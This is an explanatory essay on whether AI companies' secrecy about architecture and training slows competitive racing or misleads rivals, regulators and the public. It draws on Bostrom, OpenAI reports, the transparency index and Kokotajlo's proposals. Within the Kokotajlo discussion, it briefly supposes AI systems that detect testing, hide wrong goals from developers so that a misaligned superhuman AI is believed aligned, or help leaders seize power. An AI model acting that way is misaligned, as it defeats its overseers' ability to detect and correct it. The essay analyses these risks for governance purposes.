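# Secrecy about training and architecture at AI companies: does it slow the race or mislead outsiders?

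## What AI companies used to publish and what they now withhold

Leading AI companies now usually sell or release models without publishing their architecture or how they were trained. This secrecy is fairly recent. In 2017, a group of mostly Google researchers published the design behind most of today's language models, along with the code. By 2023, OpenAI would not say how large its newest model was.

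People who worry about the safety of advanced AI disagree about whether this change helps. Some argue that a company that keeps its methods secret slows its competitors and leaves more time for safety work. Others argue that secrecy misleads rivals, governments and the public about how far AI has come. A third group thinks companies should publish how capable their models are but not how they make them. All three are concerned about race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster and spend less on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. Leaked methods can add to that pressure by helping a rival catch up, and secrecy can add to it if a company that doesn't know how advanced its rival is assumes the worst.

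### How a large model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its architecture is the network's design, which covers the kinds of layers, how they connect and how many parameters there are. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed them to the network. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of data, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

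The resulting model continues text fluently but often ignores instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or reasoner. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total calculation used in all of this training. The final parameters are the model's weights, and whoever has them can run the model.

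A competitor could use each of these facts differently. If it knows the architecture, it can skip the designs that failed. From a description of the data, it can learn which sources to buy or collect and in what proportions to mix them. Training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters), can help it avoid ruining an expensive run, and post-training details show which tasks the company rewarded and how it graded the answers. The compute figure indicates what the result cost, which hints at whether the leader is ahead because of money or ideas, but it doesn't show how to build the model.

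### Four kinds of information

An AI company might publish four things that arguments about "openness" tend to conflate. Method disclosure means publishing the architecture, data, training procedure and compute it used to build a model. Progress disclosure means publishing how capable its models are, including internal models (ones it has trained and may be using but has not released), without saying how it built them. Safety findings are results about how models fail, what harm they can do and how to prevent it. The fourth is the model weights themselves.

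A company can release open models without being transparent. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights but are quite opaque. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and inspect its layers, but the download doesn't include a list of training sources or a record of the failed runs.

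The dispute about racing concerns methods and progress. Weights raise a separate question about who may run and modify a finished model. A company cannot take weights back once they have been released or leaked. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

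### From the transformer to GPT-4

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer architecture and tested it on translation, is a good example of how AI companies used to disclose their methods. It gives the number of layers (six in the part that reads the source sentence and six in the part that writes the translation), the datasets (4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones), the hardware (eight Nvidia P100 chips) and the training time (12 hours for the smaller models and 3.5 days for the larger). It also includes the formula for the learning rate, an estimate of the larger model's training compute ($2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations) and a link to the code.

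AI companies also published how much individual design choices mattered. Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" reported that replacing the model's eight "attention heads", the components that relate each word to the others, with a single one lowered the standard translation score by 0.9 points. Two ways of encoding word order gave nearly identical results. Competitors who read the paper didn't need to run those experiments themselves.

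OpenAI partly broke with this custom in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company declined to release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". EFF, the American digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had also withheld the training code and the full dataset. OpenAI later decided to release the model in stages, a change of policy that MIT Technology Review dates to May.

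*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of how it released GPT-2 in stages. The company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, so it released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. During those nine months it watched online forums for misuse, found minimal evidence of it, and gave four outside institutions access for research. Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University replicated the model. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group did, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a workable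 strategy for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could rebuild the rest.

Researchers argued for months about OpenAI's decision to withhold the large GPT-2 model, and some called it futile or a bid for publicity. But OpenAI published enough of the method for students to follow. The episode shows that withholding weights delays competitors only briefly when the method is public and the model is cheap to train. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a company withholds the method.

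A year later OpenAI was still fairly open about methods. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, it listed eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate of each, and stated that every one of them had trained on 300 billion tokens. Those figures let outsiders do arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which for the largest model gives

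$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, more than ten thousand times the compute of the large 2017 transformer. Anyone who wanted to know what it would take to match GPT-3 could work out the scale of the job.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, it gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI said it planned to share more with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing those two considerations against the scientific value of transparency.

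The same document describes GPT-4's capabilities in detail. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%, and it published results on dozens of other tests. It also published a chart showing that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final log-perplexity (its average error in predicting the next token of unseen text). OpenAI made the forecast by fitting a curve to smaller models trained with far less compute. The curve has the form $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$, where $C$ is training compute and $c$ is the error that no amount of compute removes. But OpenAI rescaled the chart's compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at exactly 1, which lets readers see that the prediction method works but not how much compute GPT-4 took.

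### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind had a stronger tradition of publishing than OpenAI and began restricting it later. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the article, researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of them said.

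Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also withheld research in which Google's own models performed worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If they are right, the company's rules kept back evidence of how good the models were, as well as information about how to build them. That evidence bears on progress and perhaps sometimes on safety.

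The sources were anonymous, so their account calls for some caution, but DeepMind did not deny changing its rules. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. She also reports that the tighter rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep staff. The data firm Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. Staff gave Nolan many other reasons for leaving, including better pay, low morale and stock in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how much the embargo contributed.

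### How much companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023, is the best running measurement of what companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that serves as the basis for many products.) The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant to give debates about transparency an empirical basis and to encourage companies to share more. The researchers write 100 indicators, gather what each company has disclosed about its flagship model, and count how many indicators the company satisfies. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, compute, methods and cost, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects.

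| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 |

The method changed each year, so this rise and fall in scores is not a reliable measure of how much companies' openness changed. In 2023 the team used only information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the jump. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and added companies that scored poorly, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. It also had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

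Some of the decline is still real. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the company published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points. Google lost only six and Anthropic five, which a change of questions could plausibly explain. The index's first edition came out in October 2023, seven months after the GPT-4 report, too late to record the biggest step towards secrecy about methods. The index is therefore weaker evidence of that step than of companies' failure to reverse it since.

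Wan and colleagues found the industry most opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. Data and compute are the core of method disclosure. Companies do publish evaluations of capability, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests. This gap also weakens progress disclosure, because a model trained on the test questions can score above its real ability.

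IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues infer from this spread that transparency depends mainly on how much a company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide pressures. That conclusion seems hasty for the companies most involved in racing, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues themselves suggest that these five have an incentive to avoid a very low score but not to earn a high one.

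Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, that the most capable systems were also the least transparent, and that developers were increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Stanford HAI's chapter summary, *Research and Development*, adds training duration to the list and includes OpenAI's systems among those whose details are withheld. OpenAI had published much the same facts about GPT-3 in a table.

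### Why companies withhold

Companies most readily admit to commercial motives for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company withheld details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), the DeepMind co-founder said that commercial pressure prevented his company from sharing some work as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable.

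Lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about their training data in particular. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, and a developer that lists its sources makes it easier for others to bring claims. Security is another reason, since details of hardware and internal systems could help someone trying to steal a model. The transparency index awards a point for disclosing measures against theft, so a higher score is not better in every respect. A third reason is safety, which OpenAI cited over GPT-2, fearing that someone would use the published work to do harm.

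We can't infer the effect of secrecy from a company's motive. A company that hides a training technique purely to protect its profits still denies it to every rival, and may slow them all down. If a company hides its results out of real caution, a government may still end up planning for weaker systems than the ones that exist. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, objected to DeepMind's rules because she expected them to hold back technological progress, which is close to what an advocate of secrecy hopes for. Albergotti lists private research among the things slowing AI down, and Hassabis told him that it "may be a good thing" if progress was slower.

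Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced much of the disagreement over publication to differing factual beliefs. People with the same values may still disagree because one thinks another group will soon develop and release the technology anyway, while another thinks even a delay gives defenders time to prepare. They also wanted institutions to govern decisions about publication, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

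A company's motive for secrecy helps predict what it will withhold. A company protecting its market will advertise its best scores but hide its methods and unflattering results. One that fears lawsuits will hide its data sources but may talk freely about architecture. One that fears misuse has reason to hide the recipe for a dangerous ability while warning governments that the ability exists. In 2023 OpenAI cited both competition and safety in a single sentence, without saying which reason applied to which omission.

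## The case for publishing less

The safety argument for secrecy is older than GPT-4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in 2016 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (published in the journal Global Policy in 2017), when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu still routinely presented their latest work at conferences. He was mainly concerned with the period just before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A leading developer might then need to stop and make its system safe, and he feared that if methods were widely shared, its rivals would be too close behind for it to risk stopping.

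### The lead-time argument

The argument has four steps:

1. When a leading company publishes its methods, followers can skip research that the leader paid for, so they catch up more cheaply.
2. The leader's head start shrinks, and more companies become able to compete near the frontier.
3. With rivals close behind, the leader can't stop for safety work, or add a safeguard that weakens its model, without losing its place.
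4. A leader that keeps its methods secret keeps its head start and can spend it on safety.

Whether publishing lets followers catch up more cheaply depends on how much of a model's quality comes from ideas that fit in a paper rather than from chips, data and experienced staff. It also depends on how long ideas stay secret when nobody publishes them. A leader might use its head start to work on safety, but it could just as easily use the extra months to sell products or get further ahead.

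The link between a small lead and a costly pause is closer to arithmetic. Bostrom imagines that a team needs six more months to design, build and test its controls after the rest of the AI works. Let $S$ be the months that safety work takes, $L$ the leader's head start if it keeps its methods secret, and $d$ the months of head start it loses by publishing them. If rivals don't pause as well, the leader can stop for safety work and stay in front only when its head start is longer than $S$. Publishing therefore changes the outcome only when

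$$L - d < S < L.$$

Suppose the leading company wants to pause for six months of safety work, and publishing its methods would shorten its lead by five months. If it is nine months ahead, it can pause and stay ahead only if it has kept its methods secret. A company two years ahead could publish everything and still pause, and one three months ahead will lose first place either way. So secrecy helps most when the lead is moderate, and it helps little if followers learn the methods within weeks anyway.

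Bostrom applied the same reasoning to safeguards that make a model worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a long head start could accept the slower speed until someone found a safeguard that slowed it less, but a developer with a close rival might not.

He also thought that, with enough competitors, at least one would be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each competitor has a 10% chance of being that reckless, independently of the others. With three competitors, the chance that at least one is reckless is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. With ten, it is about 65%. Real companies watch each other, so their choices aren't independent, but a larger group also finds it harder to agree on restraint.

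OpenAI expressed the same fear in its 2018 charter, which set out its principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It was concerned that the late stages of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Slowing down doesn't require secrecy, but a company that does it alone needs a lead it can give up, and advocates of secrecy want to protect that lead.

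### What Bostrom would share

Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He assessed other kinds of openness separately and came to different conclusions about them.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Good in the near term, but may tighten the race near advanced AI |
| Datasets | Much like science and code, though often useful for only one application |
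| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, provided they don't give away too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: helps society prepare but may make the race worse |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, and may build trust between competitors |

He thought almost any increase in openness would be good in the near term. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so publishing it spreads the benefit at little extra cost. He expected faster progress to bring gains across the economy, including self-driving vehicles that might eventually prevent most of the world's 1.2 million annual road deaths. He listed military uses, surveillance and lost jobs as concerns but did not think they outweighed those gains.

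Bostrom was less sure whether openness speeds up research over several years. A company that can't profit from its ideas may invest less in finding them, a concern he traced to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. But copying takes time, so an inventor has a brief monopoly even after publishing, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concluded that a rule pushing every developer towards openness might speed up or slow down progress, but that a single laboratory choosing to publish more of its basic research would probably speed it up.

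If every company hides its methods, researchers waste effort repeating one another's work, which slows the field. But secret ideas are also more profitable, and the profits may attract more investment, which could speed it up. Industry-wide secrecy could therefore preserve the leader's head start without delaying advanced AI much.

Bostrom expected small changes in openness to have only a modest effect on when advanced AI arrives, although he thought faster progress might leave safety work behind. Safety researchers would probably share most of their findings anyway, so extra openness would help them less than it would help other researchers. He put more weight on how close together the competitors are. Companies with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. A follower with the leader's algorithms but far fewer chips may still be well behind, so publication tightens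 the race most among companies that can afford similar amounts of compute.

### Reasons for more openness

Bostrom also gave several reasons to share more. One is that secrecy concentrates power. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, and he offered a toy model of how closed research favours large groups. Suppose that building an AI takes $k$ key ideas, that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of $r$ per year, and that groups share nothing. Over $y$ years, a group of $n$ researchers is more likely to succeed than a lone researcher by a factor of

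$$\left(\frac{1-e^{-rny}}{1-e^{-ry}}\right)^{k}.$$

With $ry = 0.1$, a group of ten researchers is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher if the AI takes one idea, and about 290 times as likely if it takes three. If everyone shares ideas and the winner only has to add the last one, a group's chances grow roughly in proportion to its size. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how secrecy that reduces the number of competitors also leaves the largest developers in control.

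He still thought that closer competition would, on balance, raise the risk of catastrophe, partly because a world with many independent AI powers might never coordinate well enough to control dangerous technologies. That judgement depends on one's values. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept more risk to get superintelligence sooner, along with any medical advances it brings.

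Secrecy could also make safety work worse. Outside experts can't examine a system they know nothing about. Bostrom thought developers would fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on what a system can do. Outsiders might correct that optimism, and they may also have more interest in safety as a public good than employees whose company profits from performance. A company could therefore gain several months by hiding its methods but use that time less well, because nobody independent can check its work. Bostrom suggested that developers let outsiders contribute to safety research where this wouldn't reveal too much sensitive information.

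Sharing can also reduce the motive to race. If competitors expect to benefit from advanced AI even when someone else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But this works only if they believe the developer will keep sharing. Bostrom also suggested that a project could publish early, enjoy the benefits and close up later, since methods published long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway. The two suggestions conflict, because a project that keeps the option of closing up can't credibly promise to share its results.

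Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network from a paper, because they have to tune its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and may be using different hardware. She therefore considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, and opposed releasing all the code needed to run an AGI. This weakens the general case for withholding papers, but it applies less to unusually detailed ones. When OpenAI published the batch size and learning rate of each GPT-3 model, it gave other developers some of the settings they would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

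### OpenAI's plan to publish less

In its charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's position, since it treats safety techniques differently from methods in general. People could later judge OpenAI against this plan by checking whether it published less about its methods and more about safety.

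OpenAI's charter did not give competition as a reason for withholding research, but the company did by the time it released GPT-4. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". That answer is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since a leader has to stay ahead of its competitors to be able to pause. But a company that only wants to outsell its rivals would give the same answer.

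OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would need to know how far ahead the other project was, but not what methods it used. If the project hid its progress as well as its methods, OpenAI might race against a developer it had promised to help.

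OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's approach differently in *Our principles* (2026), which lists five principles and makes no commitment either to publish research or to withhold it. He called the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, though he credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. Advocates of secrecy want to prepare for advanced AI by giving the leader time before a dangerous system exists, while Altman wants the public to have experience with weaker systems. A company can do both by selling access to a model while keeping its methods secret, but competitors can still see from each release what the company has achieved.

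### Announcements as a spur to rivals

Some advocates of secrecy worry about announcements even when a company gives no technical details. A team that doesn't know whether a goal is reachable has to consider that it might waste years of work. Once a competitor announces that it has reached the goal, the team can justify spending more on it and knows roughly what to aim for. The announcement also gives away knowledge that the competitor could have profited from. Bostrom, citing the economist Jack Hirshleifer, noted that an inventor can profit from being the first to know that a new technology has become feasible.

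An announcement can also make a rival hurry by revealing that the rival is behind. Bostrom cited a simple model he had developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which greater transparency about capabilities would on average make the race worse and reduce the chance of keeping advanced AI under control. This was true even when the information didn't help anyone design an AI. The model describes an idealised race, though, and doesn't establish that real companies behave this way.

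The GPT-2 episode doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI had described both what the model could do and how it worked. We can't tell how much the announcement alone spurred the students who rebuilt it.

A more recent disclosure, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), is closer to a pure announcement. It gave the log-perplexity of the company's successive models and described what they could do. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A competitor could take those figures as evidence that further progress in pretraining will produce more capable models, but wouldn't learn how to achieve it. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The figures come from tests on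 OpenAI's internal code, so rivals can't place their own models exactly on the same scale. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Two leading developers have therefore decided that this kind of disclosure is worth the risk of speeding up each other's work.

If announcements spur rivals, a company would have to hide its most impressive results as well as its methods to get the full benefit of secrecy. That is hard for a company that needs customers and investors. OpenAI, for example, advertised GPT-4's test scores while hiding its architecture.

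### Whether safety is a cover for commercial interest

Critics can reasonably suspect that companies cite safety to justify secrecy they want for commercial reasons. Bostrom suggested that an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might have reason to keep less careful outsiders away from its work, but he warned that most groups would probably see themselves that way whether or not it was true.

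Hiding a valuable training method is weak evidence of motive, because a cautious company and a greedy one would both do it. Withholding a result with no commercial value is better evidence. If a company finds a way to make models more dangerous that it could never sell, and that would give competitors no advantage, it has no business reason to hide it, so withholding it suggests a real concern about misuse. A company also gives up some commercial advantage when it regularly publishes safety techniques its competitors can use, or keeps quiet about a capability that would impress customers. Hiding results that merely make its products look bad, as researchers accused DeepMind of doing, suggests a commercial motive.

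A company can also show that it means what it says by accepting losses for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes two recent pauses at Anthropic. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. According to the lead-time argument, a lead makes pauses like these possible, though both concern when a company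 trains and releases models, not whether it publishes its methods.

Tech Trenches doubted that the later delay had cost Anthropic much. The company's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds were due to buy the stock that day. The blogger accepted that Anthropic had postponed something, because its share prospectus also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But outsiders had not seen the original start date and would not see when training began.

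## The case that secrecy misleads outsiders

Outsiders know too little to judge Anthropic's delay, and opponents of secrecy think this kind of ignorance can spoil much bigger decisions. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs a forecasting group, guessed that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. Anyone who relies on public information during those months is planning for weaker systems than the ones that exist.

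### Who is misled, and how

A rival that can't see how close the leader is to finishing has to guess. If it overestimates the leader's progress, it rushes and skimps on safety needlessly, but if it underestimates that progress, it may lose the race. A company that fears losing more than it fears an accident will therefore assume the leader is close and speed up. In Bostrom's race model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capabilities makes things worse. But secrecy about safety work can also do harm, because a careful company that can't see its rivals' testing may conclude that no one else is doing any.

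Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that regulators who can't assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax. A legislature that knows only about released chatbots might spend a year on rules about misinformation while a company uses an internal model to automate its own research.

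Independent safety researchers can test only the models they can reach. They may spend months on a weakness the company has already fixed, or publish reassuring results that don't hold for a newer model that plans better or detects when it is being tested.

Secrecy weakens the public's influence over AI companies. Askell and colleagues noted that consumers who can't judge a system's risk can't adjust what they will pay for it, and find it harder to pressure companies that neglect safety. People who never buy the product have even less influence, although a serious accident could hurt them just as badly.

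### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo considers an extreme case in which a company builds AGI and tells almost nobody. AGI here means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance that someone would train one before 2030.

He expects that the company would by default restrict knowledge of its latest systems to a few internal teams, its leaders and its security staff. Earlier secret projects at technology companies needed many employees, but an AGI could do much of the research itself. The leaders would have reasons to stay quiet for longer than companies do now, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and perhaps a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use the system to build stronger ones. If that works, a few months of silence would conceal far more progress than it does today.

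Even fewer people would judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen staff to be responsible for finding out whether the AI is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. This group would also decide, for example, whether to retrain a system so that people could monitor its reasoning, if retraining would take time and make the system less capable. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before concluding that it was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

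This matters because developers can notice and correct most faults, but an AI system with the wrong goals might try to stop them from noticing. If developers give wide access to such a system and it is more capable than they are, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects at least a few such failures in a hurried project that automates much of its own work. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

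If the leaders did manage to align the AI, they would hold enormous power and could train it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also imagines a smaller temptation, in which the leaders fear prosecution for their earlier recklessness and ask the AI how to avoid it. He used to think the best protection was for well-meaning people to build AGI first, but he now expects even they would be tempted to abuse it.

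Kokotajlo proposes making secret development hard. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results on a leaderboard. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and publish a safety case, a documented argument that its systems don't endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for misalignment. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident in the argument and is even less sure of the particular policies.

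If a dangerous fault is hard to find, a few dozen people under time pressure are more likely to miss it than thousands with different methods and no stake in the launch. This argument about checking holds whether or not AGI arrives by 2030, but only if outsiders can use the model, because they can't find a hidden fault by looking at a leaderboard.

The argument about power is weaker. A commenter on the essay objected that whoever chooses the AI's goals holds the power, however much the public knows, and that a government that learned of the project might seize it. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same small, biased group would still make the decisions. He hopes that more people would inform those decisions, and that a takeover would be harder if the rest of society could see it coming.

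Another reader doubted that a company could hide much, because everyone knows which problems stand between current models and AGI, such as poor memory and trouble with long tasks. Outsiders could therefore guess what a company leading in secret had improved. But a government deciding whether to act this year also needs to know how large the improvements are.

### Why he stopped worrying about announcements

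Kokotajlo once held much the same view as Bostrom, that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals speed up. He changed his mind because he came to believe that they would be racing "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to learn of such milestones through spying and hacking, whether or not a company tells the American public.

He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws a lesson about legitimacy from the same history. He accepts that governments sometimes need secrecy to prevent leaks, but thinks keeping the legislature uninformed should always require "an extremely high bar".

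The comparison supports telling legislators that a project exists and how far it has got, but not publishing its methods. Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb's implosion design and of how to enrich fissile material, which probably sped up the Soviet programme. If the United States had published these details, every other country would have had them too.

Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can is also too strong. A company's top speed depends on its budget, and a competitor's success can persuade investors to increase that budget. Whether this is harmful depends partly on timing. The blog post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* warns of an "overhang" in AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. If developers spend billions on larger models but only millions on agents, a small later investment in agents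 could suddenly improve overall performance. Spending more on agents now might make progress smoother. But this reasoning applies only to neglected areas of research and doesn't show that more investment is safe in general.

### The objection about American rivals

Commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, another reader objected more directly that Kokotajlo's measures could give domestic competitors and developers of open-weight models information they wouldn't otherwise have. China may learn a company's secrets through espionage, but American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The reader thought these rivals would speed up a great deal, because published results would point them towards the right research and help them raise money. Access to the models would also let them train their own models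 on the outputs, which is called distillation.

One participant replied that these were good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but that the proposal should be judged as a rule for the whole industry. The main question was then whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind. If not, protecting the leader's advantage gains little, and disclosure might lead people outside the industry to demand more caution. The participant suspected that investors and industry insiders already know roughly what is happening. The rest of society can easily dismiss warnings as hype because no credible source confirms them.

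The objector replied that, like Bostrom, they weren't sure whether sharing would speed up the whole field or slow it down. They added that companies that spend heavily on protecting information may also care most about safety, in which case a disclosure rule could help reckless companies at their expense. They put the chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending on balance at 2–20%. But they didn't think these points were very strong, and were sympathetic to the view that transparency would probably increase spending on safety. They also accepted that a company could guard against misuse by limiting how much each researcher used a model and having people audit about 0.1% of the transcripts.

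The two disagreed less by the end, but neither estimated how much disclosure would speed up rivals, which the objector had suggested might be the main point of disagreement. The effect probably differs between Kokotajlo's measures. A competitor can't distil a model from a leaderboard score, but giving 10,000 researchers access creates many more opportunities to copy the model's behaviour.

### Openness and trust between developers

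Kokotajlo wants a serious slowdown and thinks it would require international coordination. In "AI 2040", a later plan he wrote with many co-authors, the United States and China become extremely transparent about AI research to avoid racing. Askell and colleagues had already explained why transparency might help competitors hold back. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them be careful, but each may cut corners because it expects the others to.

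Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability $p$. Let $a$ be its payoff if both are careful, $b$ if it alone is careful, $c$ if it alone cuts corners, and $d$ if both do. Being careful is the better choice when

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

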